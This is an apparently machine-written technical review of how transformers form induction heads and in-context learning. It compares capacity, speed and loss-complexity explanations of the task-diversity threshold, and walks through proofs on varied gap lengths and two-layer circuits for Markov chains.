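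$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N\right) \approx \frac{\log N}{N},$$

and the formation time is proportional to $N/\log N$.

To check the role of the first bias, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of every sequence with a random draw. The head still formed, but as predicted, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because matching had to develop first.

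Other studies find different laws, partly because the tasks differ. Nguyen and Reddy found that formation time was proportional to $N$, while Muşat and colleagues found that it was proportional to $N^2$. In the latter's task, the relevant item occurs only once among $N$ pairs, whereas in a Markov chain the current state occurs repeatedly and the small excesses from all its occurrences add up.

| Study | Task | Network and training | Formation time | Change when $N$ goes from 256 to 512 |
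|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Find one of $N$ items with its label attached | One attention layer and a feed-forward network, plain gradient descent | $N$ | 2 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Predict the state after a chain of $N$ states | Two attention layers, relative positions, plain gradient descent | $N/\log N$ | 1.8 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Predict at every position of the chain | Same | $N/(\log N)^2$ | 1.6 times |
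| Muşat and colleagues | Find one of $N$ items with its label in the next position | Two attention layers, three trainable parameters, all starting at zero | $N^2$ | 4 times |

The two laws for Markov chains also held in a larger transformer with learned embeddings and a nonlinear readout, as long as it used relative position biases and plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, formation time was roughly constant when the network predicted at every position. This makes sense because the rescaling can cancel a factor such as $(\log N)^2/N$ that multiplies all the gradients. With rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, neither law held.

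The transformer used to produce the phase diagram was trained with AdamW and uses rotary encoding, so the $N/\log N$ law doesn't apply to it, although the law was meant to explain its behaviour.

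## Experiments that test rival explanations of the diversity threshold

The two explanations of the diversity threshold discussed so far are that the model runs out of room to memorize (capacity) and that it learns the general rule before it finishes memorizing (speed). A third, the loss-complexity explanation, is that training trades off predictive accuracy against simplicity. A table of stored items predicts the training data better than a general rule does, but it is more complex, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. More variety in the data makes the table longer, which strengthens the bias against it.

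| Explanation | Larger model | Longer training | After very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Raises the threshold, because more items fit | Raises the threshold only until the memory is full | Above the threshold, the in-context solution stays |
| Speed | Matters only if it speeds up one solution more than the other | Has little effect once one solution has removed the error | The in-context solution stays unless memorizing gives a lower loss or weight decay erodes it |
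| Loss-complexity | Raises the threshold if larger models penalize complexity less | Keeps raising the threshold | Memorization takes over wherever it predicts the training data better |

All three can accommodate a threshold that rises with model size, so long training runs are a better test.

### Regression with a limited set of tasks

The best-known threshold experiment concerns linear regression, not induction heads. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example paired a vector $x$ of eight random numbers with a target $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$. In training, each sequence used a single hidden vector $w$ from a fixed set of $M$ vectors, the training tasks. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used vectors $w$ from outside this set.

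They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor averages the $M$ stored vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. Ridge regression ignores the stored vectors and estimates $w$ from the examples alone:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose that $w$ is a single number, the stored values are 1 and 3, and a new task has $w = 1.8$. After ten examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.8$, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, ridge regression gives $18/10.25 \approx 1.76$. The memorizing predictor finds the value 1 about nine million times as likely as 3, so it predicts with $w = 1$. Further examples don't help it.

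With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, it did increasingly well on new ones. To locate the threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. The extra data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and closer when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they increased the batch size or the number of training steps.

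A network with half the layers and half the embedding size had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Capacity may therefore limit the small network but not the large one, as Raventós and colleagues suggest.

They also tested a simple version of the capacity explanation, in which the network stores every task imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in the memorizing predictor with a Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud's width to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so imprecise storage alone doesn't explain its success, though limited capacity could still have led it to learn a different algorithm.

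The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension of the problem doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to about 65,000 in 32. If storage were the only limit, a given network should have a lower threshold in higher dimensions, because longer vectors take up more room. The threshold could have risen because the general solution takes longer to learn in higher dimensions, but the context length and noise changed too.

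Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. This fits a bias towards simple solutions, but weight decay doesn't always help generalization. In Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task, strong decay on the attention head eliminated the matching solution.

Raventós and colleagues then trained the small network for two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not move. With few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. This turn came at a time proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 39 per cent. With more than 1,024 tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression at the end of training, although the power law predicted that it would have turned away by then. This departure from the power law suggests that too little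 training doesn't fully explain the threshold. However, they acknowledge that the finite runs and decaying learning rate could also have held back a late change.

### A threshold that depends on when one looks

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied Markov chains, a task on which transformers do form induction heads. Their experiments produced the phase diagram whose four strategies Gibson and colleagues later traced to circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from between 4 and 2,048 chains. After 839 steps, networks trained on more than 64 chains did almost as well on new chains as on training chains.

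For the network trained on 128 chains, error on new chains fell sharply around step 600, when the induction head formed, but later rose again, while the network continued to do well on the training chains. It therefore counts as generalizing at step 839 but would not much later.

Park and colleagues could describe each network's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four strategies. The weights changed with the number of chains, the training time and the length of the context at test time. These results support the idea that the strategies compete. But Park and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each condition, so the results don't explain why one strategy wins.

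### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced the separately fitted weights with a formula. They used the regression task, a version of Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task with noisy items, and an urn task. In the urn task, each sequence is a series of draws from one of $D$ urns, and the model predicts the type of the next ball. Each task has an ideal memorizing predictor and an ideal generalizing predictor. The formula gives the memorizing predictor a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and the generalizing predictor the rest, where

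$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. The complexities $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the sizes of the two predictors' code and data after compression. The exponent $1-\alpha$ reflects the diminishing value of further training, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

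For illustration, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term be 10, so that $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 10$. Memorization then has a weight of 0.7 per cent after 2,500 steps, 50 per cent after 10,000 and 99.3 per cent after 22,500. If a larger set of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the loss advantage, the halfway point moves from 10,000 steps to 160,000. As the two predictors' losses become nearly equal, the halfway point grows without limit. On this account, the diversity threshold is the level of task diversity above which memorization would take over only after training has ended.

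They fitted the constants on some combinations of diversity and training time and used them to predict the results for the others. Across 72 sets of 11 training runs, the predicted weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with the transformer's measured position between the two predictors. In the urn task, the time until memorization took over grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, though the last two measured times did not fit the predicted curve. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorization, which the formula fitted with a smaller $\beta$.

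The urn experiments used a one-layer transformer that never formed an induction head. It still showed a diversity threshold and lost its general solution with further training, so neither effect is specific to induction heads.

The weakest part of the formula is its measure of complexity, because a program that compresses well may still be hard for a transformer to learn. This was a problem in the item-label task, where the general solution is to copy the label of a similar item in the context. In three conditions with 16-dimensional items, the transformers memorized more at low diversity than the formula predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the copying predictor by five to get a good fit. So the measure seems to underestimate the complexity of copying, the operation that matters most for an induction head.

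Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues also studied the regression task in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the paper reaches a similar trade-off from a different theory. Its measure of complexity depends on the architecture rather than on general-purpose compression, but it could only be used for qualitative predictions.

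### The dispute about long training

Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the regression threshold. They measure a network $h$'s position between the generalizing predictor $G$ and the memorizing predictor $M$ as

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. A value of 0 means that the network matches $G$, and 1 means that it matches $M$. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, this value continued to rise over 100,000 steps, even though the network was still getting closer to ridge regression. They take this as a refutation of the claim that more training above the threshold only favours the general solution.

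Both observations can be true. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart. If the network's distance from $G$ falls from 4 to 3 while its distance from $M$ falls from 12 to 9, $d_{\text{rel}}$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the network has moved closer to both predictors, including ridge regression. A rising $d_{\text{rel}}$ therefore doesn't mean that generalization has started to decline.

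The main disagreement is about what would happen with much more training. Wurgaft and colleagues expect memorization to take over eventually, but some of their own runs levelled off before $d_{\text{rel}}$ reached 1. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some runs closer to the predicted curve, but this effect depended on how long the learning rate took to warm up. A regression run followed the curve with a warm-up of 500 steps, but not with one of 5,000. These experiments don't settle whether memorization always takes over eventually.

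### Circuits that share a layer

The explanations so far treat memorization and the general solution as rivals. Singh and colleagues studied how the two can also help each other. They used the two-layer network described earlier, in which a circuit that relies on remembered labels (the recall circuit) replaced the induction circuit.

The training data contained 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each. To test which circuit dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two images in the context. An induction head outputs the swapped label, while the recall circuit outputs the label from training. Both circuits were active between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the model gradually shifted from relying on induction to relying on recall.

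They then combined layers from different stages of training. Earlier versions of the network behaved almost as before when given the fully trained second layer, except for the very earliest versions. The same second layer therefore works for both circuits. When they instead fixed the first layer at one stage, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that stage.

In the recall circuit, each label in the first layer attends to itself instead of to the image before it. The second layer then finds the label it has learned to associate with the new image and copies that label to the output, as it does with the matching label in the induction circuit.

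As described earlier, a finished second layer made induction much easier to learn, perhaps because that layer had once been part of an induction circuit. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only recall could solve, then transferred its second layer, at various stages of training, to networks that had to learn induction. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences helped these networks learn it, but earlier and later ones didn't. A partly trained recall circuit therefore contains parts that induction can use, while a fully trained one is probably too specialized.

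Another experiment continued training the recall-only network on the ordinary data, starting from different stages of its recall-only training. An induction circuit formed temporarily when the switch came early, but never formed when it came late. This supports the speed explanation, because a large enough head start for recall prevented induction.

As expected, no induction circuit appeared with only 1,600 classes and five drawings of each. Singh and colleagues suspect that recall formed too quickly. They say their group's earlier study, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), found that more classes delay the loss of in-context learning.

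Singh and colleagues capture both cooperation and competition in a toy model with four vectors. Vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first-layer part of the induction circuit, and $d$ for the first-layer part of the recall circuit. With stars for the target values, the loss is

$$L = (E_{\text{ind}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{rec}} + \kappa\,\|a \otimes d\|^2,$$

$$E_{\text{ind}} = \|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2, \qquad E_{\text{rec}} = \|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2.$$

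The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each circuit needs all three of its parts. The term with $\kappa$ penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. Either circuit can bring the loss to zero if $\mu = 0$, but only recall can if $\mu > 0$. Singh and colleagues gave $d$ 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes $d$ slower to learn. In simulations with $\mu > 0$, induction formed first and then disappeared as $d$ grew, whereas it stayed in those with $\mu = 0$.

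The toy model suggested that induction would persist if it were as accurate as recall, so Singh and colleagues tried identical images, which are easier to match than two drawings of the same character. This change preserved induction in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer network with feed-forward layers, where induction showed no sign of decline by the end of training.

Even a long training run may not show the final outcome. In one two-layer network with feed-forward layers, in-context learning disappeared and later returned, so Singh and colleagues avoided claims about the final state of small networks with such layers.

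### Simplicity and learning speed

A bias towards simple solutions may partly be a difference in learning speed. In Singh and colleagues' toy model, the longer vector $d$ is more complex and slower to learn. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, more items make the table longer and memorization slower. Wurgaft and colleagues don't explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off between loss and complexity in their formula, so a race between circuits could produce it.

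However, the two explanations differ in some of their predictions. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-token attention without changing the loss or code length of any solution, and the boundary for Markov chains roughly doubled. The loss-complexity formula could fit this result with new constants but wouldn't have predicted it. The formula also predicts the same solution for any two runs with the same diversity and training time, but otherwise identical runs near the threshold can end up with different solutions. A race whose outcome depends on the initial weights explains this difference.

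Speed alone doesn't explain why a network would lose an in-context solution it has already learned. That happens only if memorization gives a lower loss, as it does on Markov chains, or if weight decay erodes the in-context solution. Capacity also matters, because memorization can give a lower loss only if the network can store enough of the training data. The three explanations therefore partly address different questions: which solution forms first, whether another would be better, and whether the network has the capacity for it.

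The evidence for this division comes mostly from tasks that involve induction heads or the matching step within them. It is less clear whether the division also applies to regression. Raventós and colleagues varied model size, weight decay and training time, each of which can affect speed, capacity and the penalty on complexity at the same time. An experiment that slowed only one of the two solutions, as Gibson and colleagues did for Markov chains, would be a much sharper test.

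## Proofs that varied distances select the induction head

A network can learn a positional shortcut instead of an induction head, even if it memorizes no tokens, items or tasks. But Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns an induction head if the distances in its training data vary enough.

### Equal gaps in training, unequal gaps in the test

In the training sequences, $\ell$ filler tokens come before each occurrence of the trigger. This is the equal-gap form described earlier, on which the shortcut is always right. For each sequence, the generator picks one of $N_{\text{trg}}$ triggers, draws the gap $\ell$ with probability $q_\ell$, and takes the answer and fillers from the remaining tokens in a vocabulary of size $N$. The second trigger is at position $T(\ell) = 2\ell + 3$, and the answer is exactly in the middle, at position $\ell + 2$.

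The OOD test uses the same tokens as training but makes the two gaps unequal. Suppose the training gaps range from 3 to 8, and a test sequence has 2 fillers before the first trigger and 10 between the triggers. The second trigger is at position 15, as it was in every training sequence with a gap of 6. The answer is now at position 4, but the shortcut still copies from position 8. In the theorem, a model generalizes only if its top prediction is right for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length.

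The model has a single attention layer. Its input at each position consists of three one-hot vectors (vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), for the position, the token and the preceding token:

$$x_t = \begin{bmatrix} p_t \\ e(z_t) \\ e(z_{t-1}) \end{bmatrix}.$$

The third part replaces a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for the matching. A value matrix $W_V$ maps what the layer attends to directly to logits. Both $W_V$ and the key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on $W_V$, then one large step on $W_{KQ}$.

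### One gradient step writes both solutions

Before the first step, the model attends equally to all positions. As in the calculation by Bietti and colleagues, the step on $W_V$ makes attention to a token raise that token's logit. Since the input also includes the preceding token, attending to a position raises the logit of the token before it too. Two positions therefore support the correct answer: $\ell + 2$, which holds the answer, and $\ell + 3$, which follows it.

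The step on $W_{KQ}$ then strengthens attention to these two positions. In a single sequence, position $t$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{T}\, v_t\, (x_t - \bar x)\, x_T^\top$$

to the update, where $v_t$ measures how much more the position supports the correct answer than other tokens, and $\bar x$ is the average input in the sequence. At the answer's position, $x_t$ contains the position $p_{\ell+2}$, the answer and the preceding trigger $w$. The query $x_T$ contains the position $p_T$, the trigger $w$ and a filler.

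Over many sequences, the answers and fillers keep changing, so their contributions spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. The positions and the trigger recur. With one gap length and one trigger, and leaving out smaller terms, the result is

$$W_{KQ} \propto \frac{1}{T(\ell)} \begin{bmatrix} p_{\ell+2} + p_{\ell+3} \\ 0 \\ e(w) \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p_{T(\ell)}^\top & e(w)^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

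Multiplying this out gives an associative memory with several links. One goes from position $T(\ell)$ to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$, wherever the first trigger actually stands. This is the positional shortcut. Another goes from the current token $w$ to any position whose preceding token is $w$, which is the matching step of an induction head. Setting aside the remaining cross terms for now, we can write the matrix as a positional term plus an induction term:

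$$\frac{1}{T(\ell)} \begin{bmatrix} p_{\ell+2} + p_{\ell+3} \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p_{T(\ell)}^\top & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \;+\; \frac{1}{T(\ell)} \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ e(w) \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & e(w)^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

### Why variety weakens only the shortcut

With several gap lengths and several triggers, the matrix is an average over all the training sequences. Only sequences with gap $\ell$ strengthen the link from position $T(\ell)$ to position $\ell+2$. All sequences with trigger $w$ strengthen the matching link for $w$, whatever their gap, because the answer always comes right after the trigger. The two kinds of link therefore have strengths

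$$\text{positional: } \frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)}, \qquad \text{matching: } \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}} \sum_{\ell} \frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)}.$$

Mixing gap lengths splits the positional signal over many separate links, but not the matching signal. Adding triggers splits the matching signal instead, because sequences with any trigger strengthen the same positional links, but only sequences with its own trigger strengthen each matching link. Varied distances therefore help the induction head here, while varied triggers make it harder to learn.

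With two triggers, these formulas give:

| Training gaps | Strongest positional link | Matching link for each trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Uniform from 3 to 8 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Kawata and colleagues trained the model in both settings and plotted the key-query matrices, which showed the same reversal. With a fixed gap of 3, a link from position 9 to position 5 dominated the induction component. With gaps from 3 to 8, the positional links weakened and the matching links stood out.

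In the item-label task, memorization could develop first. Here, the same gradient step strengthens both solutions, and the outcome depends on how much it strengthens each link. The training loss favours neither solution. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) instead studies a target that itself mixes attention to positions with attention to token content. It analyses the solution with the lowest training loss, so it concerns which mechanism fits the data better rather than which one the first gradient favours.

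### The max-sum ratio

To predict which solution wins, one can compare the strongest positional link with the total signal for matching. Kawata and colleagues call this comparison the max-sum ratio. They replace $T(\ell)$ with $\ell$, which changes the result only by a constant factor:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A fixed gap gives a ratio of 1. If gaps are uniform from 3 to 8, the probabilities cancel and

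$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8} \approx 0.27.$$

With $K$ different gap lengths, the ratio can't fall below $1/K$. How close it gets to this minimum depends on the lengths as well as their number, because short sequences give stronger gradients. The six gap lengths from 30 to 35 give a ratio of about 0.18, close to the minimum of 0.167, although they span no wider a range than the lengths from 3 to 8.

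Their main theorem covers training on unlimited data and establishes two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. Below the lower threshold, the trained model generalizes to all pairs of gaps. Above the upper one, it fails on some OOD sequences. The theorem does not cover values of $R$ between the two.

The proof of failure constructs such a sequence. It uses the length for which the positional link is strongest, moves the first trigger away from its usual place and fills both gaps with copies of a single token $u$. The shortcut attends to a $u$, so the model predicts $u$. The proof doesn't show that the model fails on all unequal gaps. If the two gaps add up to an odd number, for example, the second trigger is at an even position, which it never occupied in training, so no positional link starts there.

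The proof of success compares attention scores. If the matching score is at least twice every other score, a sufficiently large step makes the model put nearly all its attention on the correct position. This requires

$$\eta_V\, \eta_{KQ} \gtrsim \frac{N^3}{N_{\text{trg}}^3}\log N,$$

where $\eta_V$ and $\eta_{KQ}$ are the two step sizes and $\eta_V$ stays below a constant. Such a large step also turns a modest difference between the links into an almost complete switch from one solution to the other.

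The thresholds scale as $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, but this doesn't determine their values for a small number of triggers. With four triggers, the inequalities in the proof guarantee success only below a ratio of about 0.01. They guarantee failure only if there are more than 40 triggers. The inequalities are loose, so the actual switch could happen at a much higher ratio or with far fewer triggers. The theorem also assumes that the vocabulary is much larger than the text length and that training gaps are at least 4.

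### Limited training data

A second theorem gives the same kind of thresholds for a finite number of training sequences. With high probability, it is enough to have

$$M_{KQ} \gtrsim \frac{N^3}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\Big(\sum_\ell \sqrt{q_\ell}\Big)^2, \qquad M_V \gtrsim \frac{N^5}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\left(\frac{\sum_\ell \sqrt{q_\ell}}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}\right)^2$$

sequences for the two steps, apart from factors that grow like powers of $\log N$. The proof splits the data by gap length and answer, and shows that the average gradient in each part is close to its value on unlimited data.

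For gaps spread uniformly over $K$ lengths, $(\sum_\ell \sqrt{q_\ell})^2$ equals $K$, so the guarantee requires more sequences when the data is more varied. Going from a fixed gap of 3 to gaps from 3 to 8 multiplies the required number of sequences by 6 for the key-query matrix and by about 16 for the value matrix.

These numbers are sufficient, but probably far larger than the model needs. Even with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, $N^5$ is about a million, while Kawata and colleagues used 8,192 sequences in their one-layer experiments.

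### The cheapest mix of gaps

Longer gaps lower the ratio but require more training compute, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the gap distribution with the smallest average $\ell^2$ that still satisfies $R \le 1/N_{\text{trg}}$.

This requires at least $N_{\text{trg}}$ different gap lengths. With exactly that many, every $q_\ell/\ell$ has to be equal, so the probability of a gap must be proportional to its length. The shortest possible choice uses gaps from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$:

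$$q_\ell = \frac{2\ell}{N_{\text{trg}}(N_{\text{trg}}+1)}.$$

They prove that no other distribution is as cheap, including those with more gap lengths. For four triggers, the probabilities of gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A uniform distribution needs much longer sequences to reach the same ratio:

| Gap distribution | Max-sum ratio | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, with probability proportional to length | 0.25 | 10 |
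| Uniform from 3 to 10 | 0.23 | 47.5 |
| Uniform from 1 to 31 | 0.248 | 336 |

A uniform distribution starting at 1 does so badly because the shortest gap dominates the ratio. The longest gap has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers, reaching 1,674 for eight triggers. If the shortest gap is proportional to the number of triggers, the number of gap lengths only has to grow in proportion too.

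The advice to use longer gaps more often is probably more useful than the exact probabilities. The calculation sets the unknown constant in the threshold to 1, and its solution includes gaps of 1 to 3, which the theorem excludes. It also minimizes the computation per sequence, not the total computation for training. Kawata and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice could change if some distributions need more sequences than others.

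### Which token the trained models copy

In the one-layer experiments, Kawata and colleagues trained models on gaps drawn uniformly from $\ell_{\min}$ to $\ell_{\max}$, for all combinations between 3 and 15 with $\ell_{\min} < \ell_{\max}$. They tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. The total length of each test sequence also occurred in training, so the test measured the effect of moving the first trigger rather than the ability to handle longer texts.

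They mapped accuracy against $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$. For a given $\ell_{\min}$, accuracy tended to rise with $\ell_{\max}$. With more triggers, models needed a larger $\ell_{\max}$ to succeed. Both trends agree with the theory, even though small vocabularies and gaps of 3 fall outside its assumptions.

The theory also predicts which wrong token a model will choose. In the first kind of error, the model copies from the middle of the sequence, where the answer would be if the gaps were equal. In the earlier example, with the second trigger at position 15, the model would copy from position 8.

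The second kind of error comes from one of the cross terms in the gradient step, which links the trigger token to the positions where answers usually appear, regardless of where the second trigger is. The shortest gap produces the strongest of these links, so the model may copy from position $\ell_{\min} + 2$, which is position 5 in the example. The link for gap $\ell$ has strength $q_\ell/(N_{\text{trg}}\,T(\ell))$. With one trigger, it is as strong as the positional link for the same gap, but it weakens as the number of triggers grows, so these errors should be most common when there are few triggers.

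Errors of the first kind were more frequent when $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ were close together. Both kinds became rarer as $\ell_{\max}$ increased. These error patterns are better evidence for the theory than accuracy alone, since a model could fail on unequal gaps for many reasons. The error rates are slightly inflated, though, because they include cases where the predicted wrong position happened to contain the right answer.

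### A three-layer model

Kawata and colleagues then trained a more ordinary transformer with three attention layers, feed-forward layers, and separate key and query matrices. They used AdamW to train all its parameters together and did not supply the preceding token. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, including one trigger, and the gaps were up to 40 long.

OOD accuracy again improved with more varied gaps, and both kinds of shortcut error became less common. The transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model. This is expected because the single huge step in the theory exaggerates small differences between links, while AdamW takes many smaller steps.

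The experiment supports the effect of varied gaps beyond the one-layer model, but it used only one trigger, so it can't test the $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ scaling. The maps show only the model's outputs, so they don't establish that it contains an induction head. Training stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90 per cent. A longer run might have produced a different map, since other models often changed their solution later in training.

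### One layer, one step and one-hot positions

Under the theorem, varied gaps favour matching when the model already knows which token came before each position. A real transformer has to learn a previous-token head first, and it may do this badly. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports scores between 0.26 and 0.84 for two-layer models on an induction task with longer sequences, depending on the position encoding. It attributes the variation to the previous-token head, which absolute encodings support poorly. Varied gaps might therefore favour the induction head in the second layer without producing a working circuit, if the first layer fails. Kawata and colleagues leave training the two layers jointly to future work.

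Taking one step per matrix is easier to defend as a description of early training. On a different task, recognizing a formal language, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) finds that ordinary gradient descent also learns the output layer before the attention weights. This supports updating $W_V$ first, but it doesn't show whether the balance between the two links would last through thousands more steps. Equal-gap sequences never directly penalize the shortcut, so the training answers don't force the model to unlearn it.

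The one-hot position vectors matter most for the dilution argument. As with the absolute encoding that Wang and Sato studied, every position has its own vector, so the shortcut needs a separate link for each length, and varying the lengths weakens each link. But "copy from the middle" is a single rule that works for all gap lengths. If a model's position vectors let it represent this rule directly, every gap length would strengthen the same shortcut, and mixing lengths might not help. The three-layer model also has one-hot positions, so neither experiment rules this out.

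Relative encodings would change the shortcut in another way. The answer is $\ell + 1$ steps before the second trigger, so a fixed gap lets the model copy from a fixed distance back. With mixed gaps, that distance varies, and the model would first have to work out the text's length. Kawata and colleagues also leave open which shortcuts arise with relative encodings.

As in the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues, the matching links cover only the training triggers, so the theorem guarantees generalization to new positions of those triggers but not to new triggers.

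## Proofs for two-layer circuits on unseen transition rules

Several proofs also cover how a first layer learns to fetch each token's predecessor, a step that Kawata and colleagues left out. Some of these proofs use Markov chains, where the unfamiliar input is a new transition rule.

The training prior is the probability distribution from which the generator draws a new rule for each training sequence. To prove that a trained circuit works on rules outside this prior, one has to show that suitable weights exist, that gradient descent gets close to them, and that the error on a new rule stays small. Showing that the weights exist isn't enough, because training might never reach them. A convergence theorem may also be insufficient, because it may bound only the average loss over the prior, and a circuit with a low average loss could still fail on a rule that the prior never produces.

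### A guarantee for new rules

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves all of this for a simplified transformer. In its task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent, and the pattern of parents is the same in every sequence. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token. The generator draws a table $\pi$ from the prior and produces a sequence of $T$ tokens, choosing the last one uniformly at random. The model has to predict the token that follows.

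The model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. The first layer's key-query matrix has one entry for each pair of positions and ignores the tokens. The second layer's key-query matrix has one entry for each pair of tokens. All other weights are fixed, and the second layer copies whatever it attends to directly into the prediction. Training starts with zeros in the first matrix and a small multiple of the identity in the second. Gradient descent on unlimited data trains the first matrix alone, then the second.

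The prior over transition tables must meet four conditions. With $S$ states, every transition must have a probability above $\gamma/S$ for some constant $\gamma > 0$. The next state must depend noticeably on the current one. Relabelling the states must leave the prior unchanged, and the average of its tables must be uniform.

If the sequences are long enough, the trained model's loss is then close to the minimum. For new rules, the guarantee covers any table $\tilde\pi$ whose entries are all at least $\gamma/S$, however unlike the training rules it is. For a Markov chain, with probability at least 0.99 over the test sequence,

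$$\max_j\,\big|\hat\pi(j|z_T) - \tilde\pi(j|z_T)\big| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified positive constant.

A prior over only three chains can meet these conditions. One example uses the earlier three states on a circle and gives equal probability to the clockwise chain, the anticlockwise chain and a "staying" chain that repeats its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. This prior qualifies for any $\gamma$ below 0.3. Training then uses only three rules, but the guarantee covers every three-state transition table with entries of at least 0.1.

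### How the first layer finds the previous token

At the start, each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions, and the second layer barely favours matches. The prediction is therefore close to $\mu$, the long-run frequencies of the states.

Suppose that position $i$ now attends slightly more to position $j$. Its key then contains more of the token $z_j$. If $z_j$ is the same as the final token, the final position attends more to $i$ and gives $z_i$ a higher probability. This helps if $z_i$ follows $z_j$ more often than its overall frequency would suggest. The average benefit is

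$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(z_i|z_j)}{\mu(z_i)}\right] - 1,$$

and the gradient strengthens the link from $i$ to the position where $g_{ij}$ is largest.

In the clockwise chain, every state has a long-run frequency of 1/3. If $j$ is the previous position, the ratio is $0.8/(1/3) = 2.4$ in 80 per cent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. The benefit is therefore $0.8 \times 2.4 + 0.2 \times 0.3 - 1 = 0.98$. The same calculation for other positions gives:

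| Position attended to | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Staying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | −0.70 | −0.70 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Previous | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two back | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Three back | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Four back | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Averaged over the prior, the previous position clearly wins, even though the layer starts with no preference for it.

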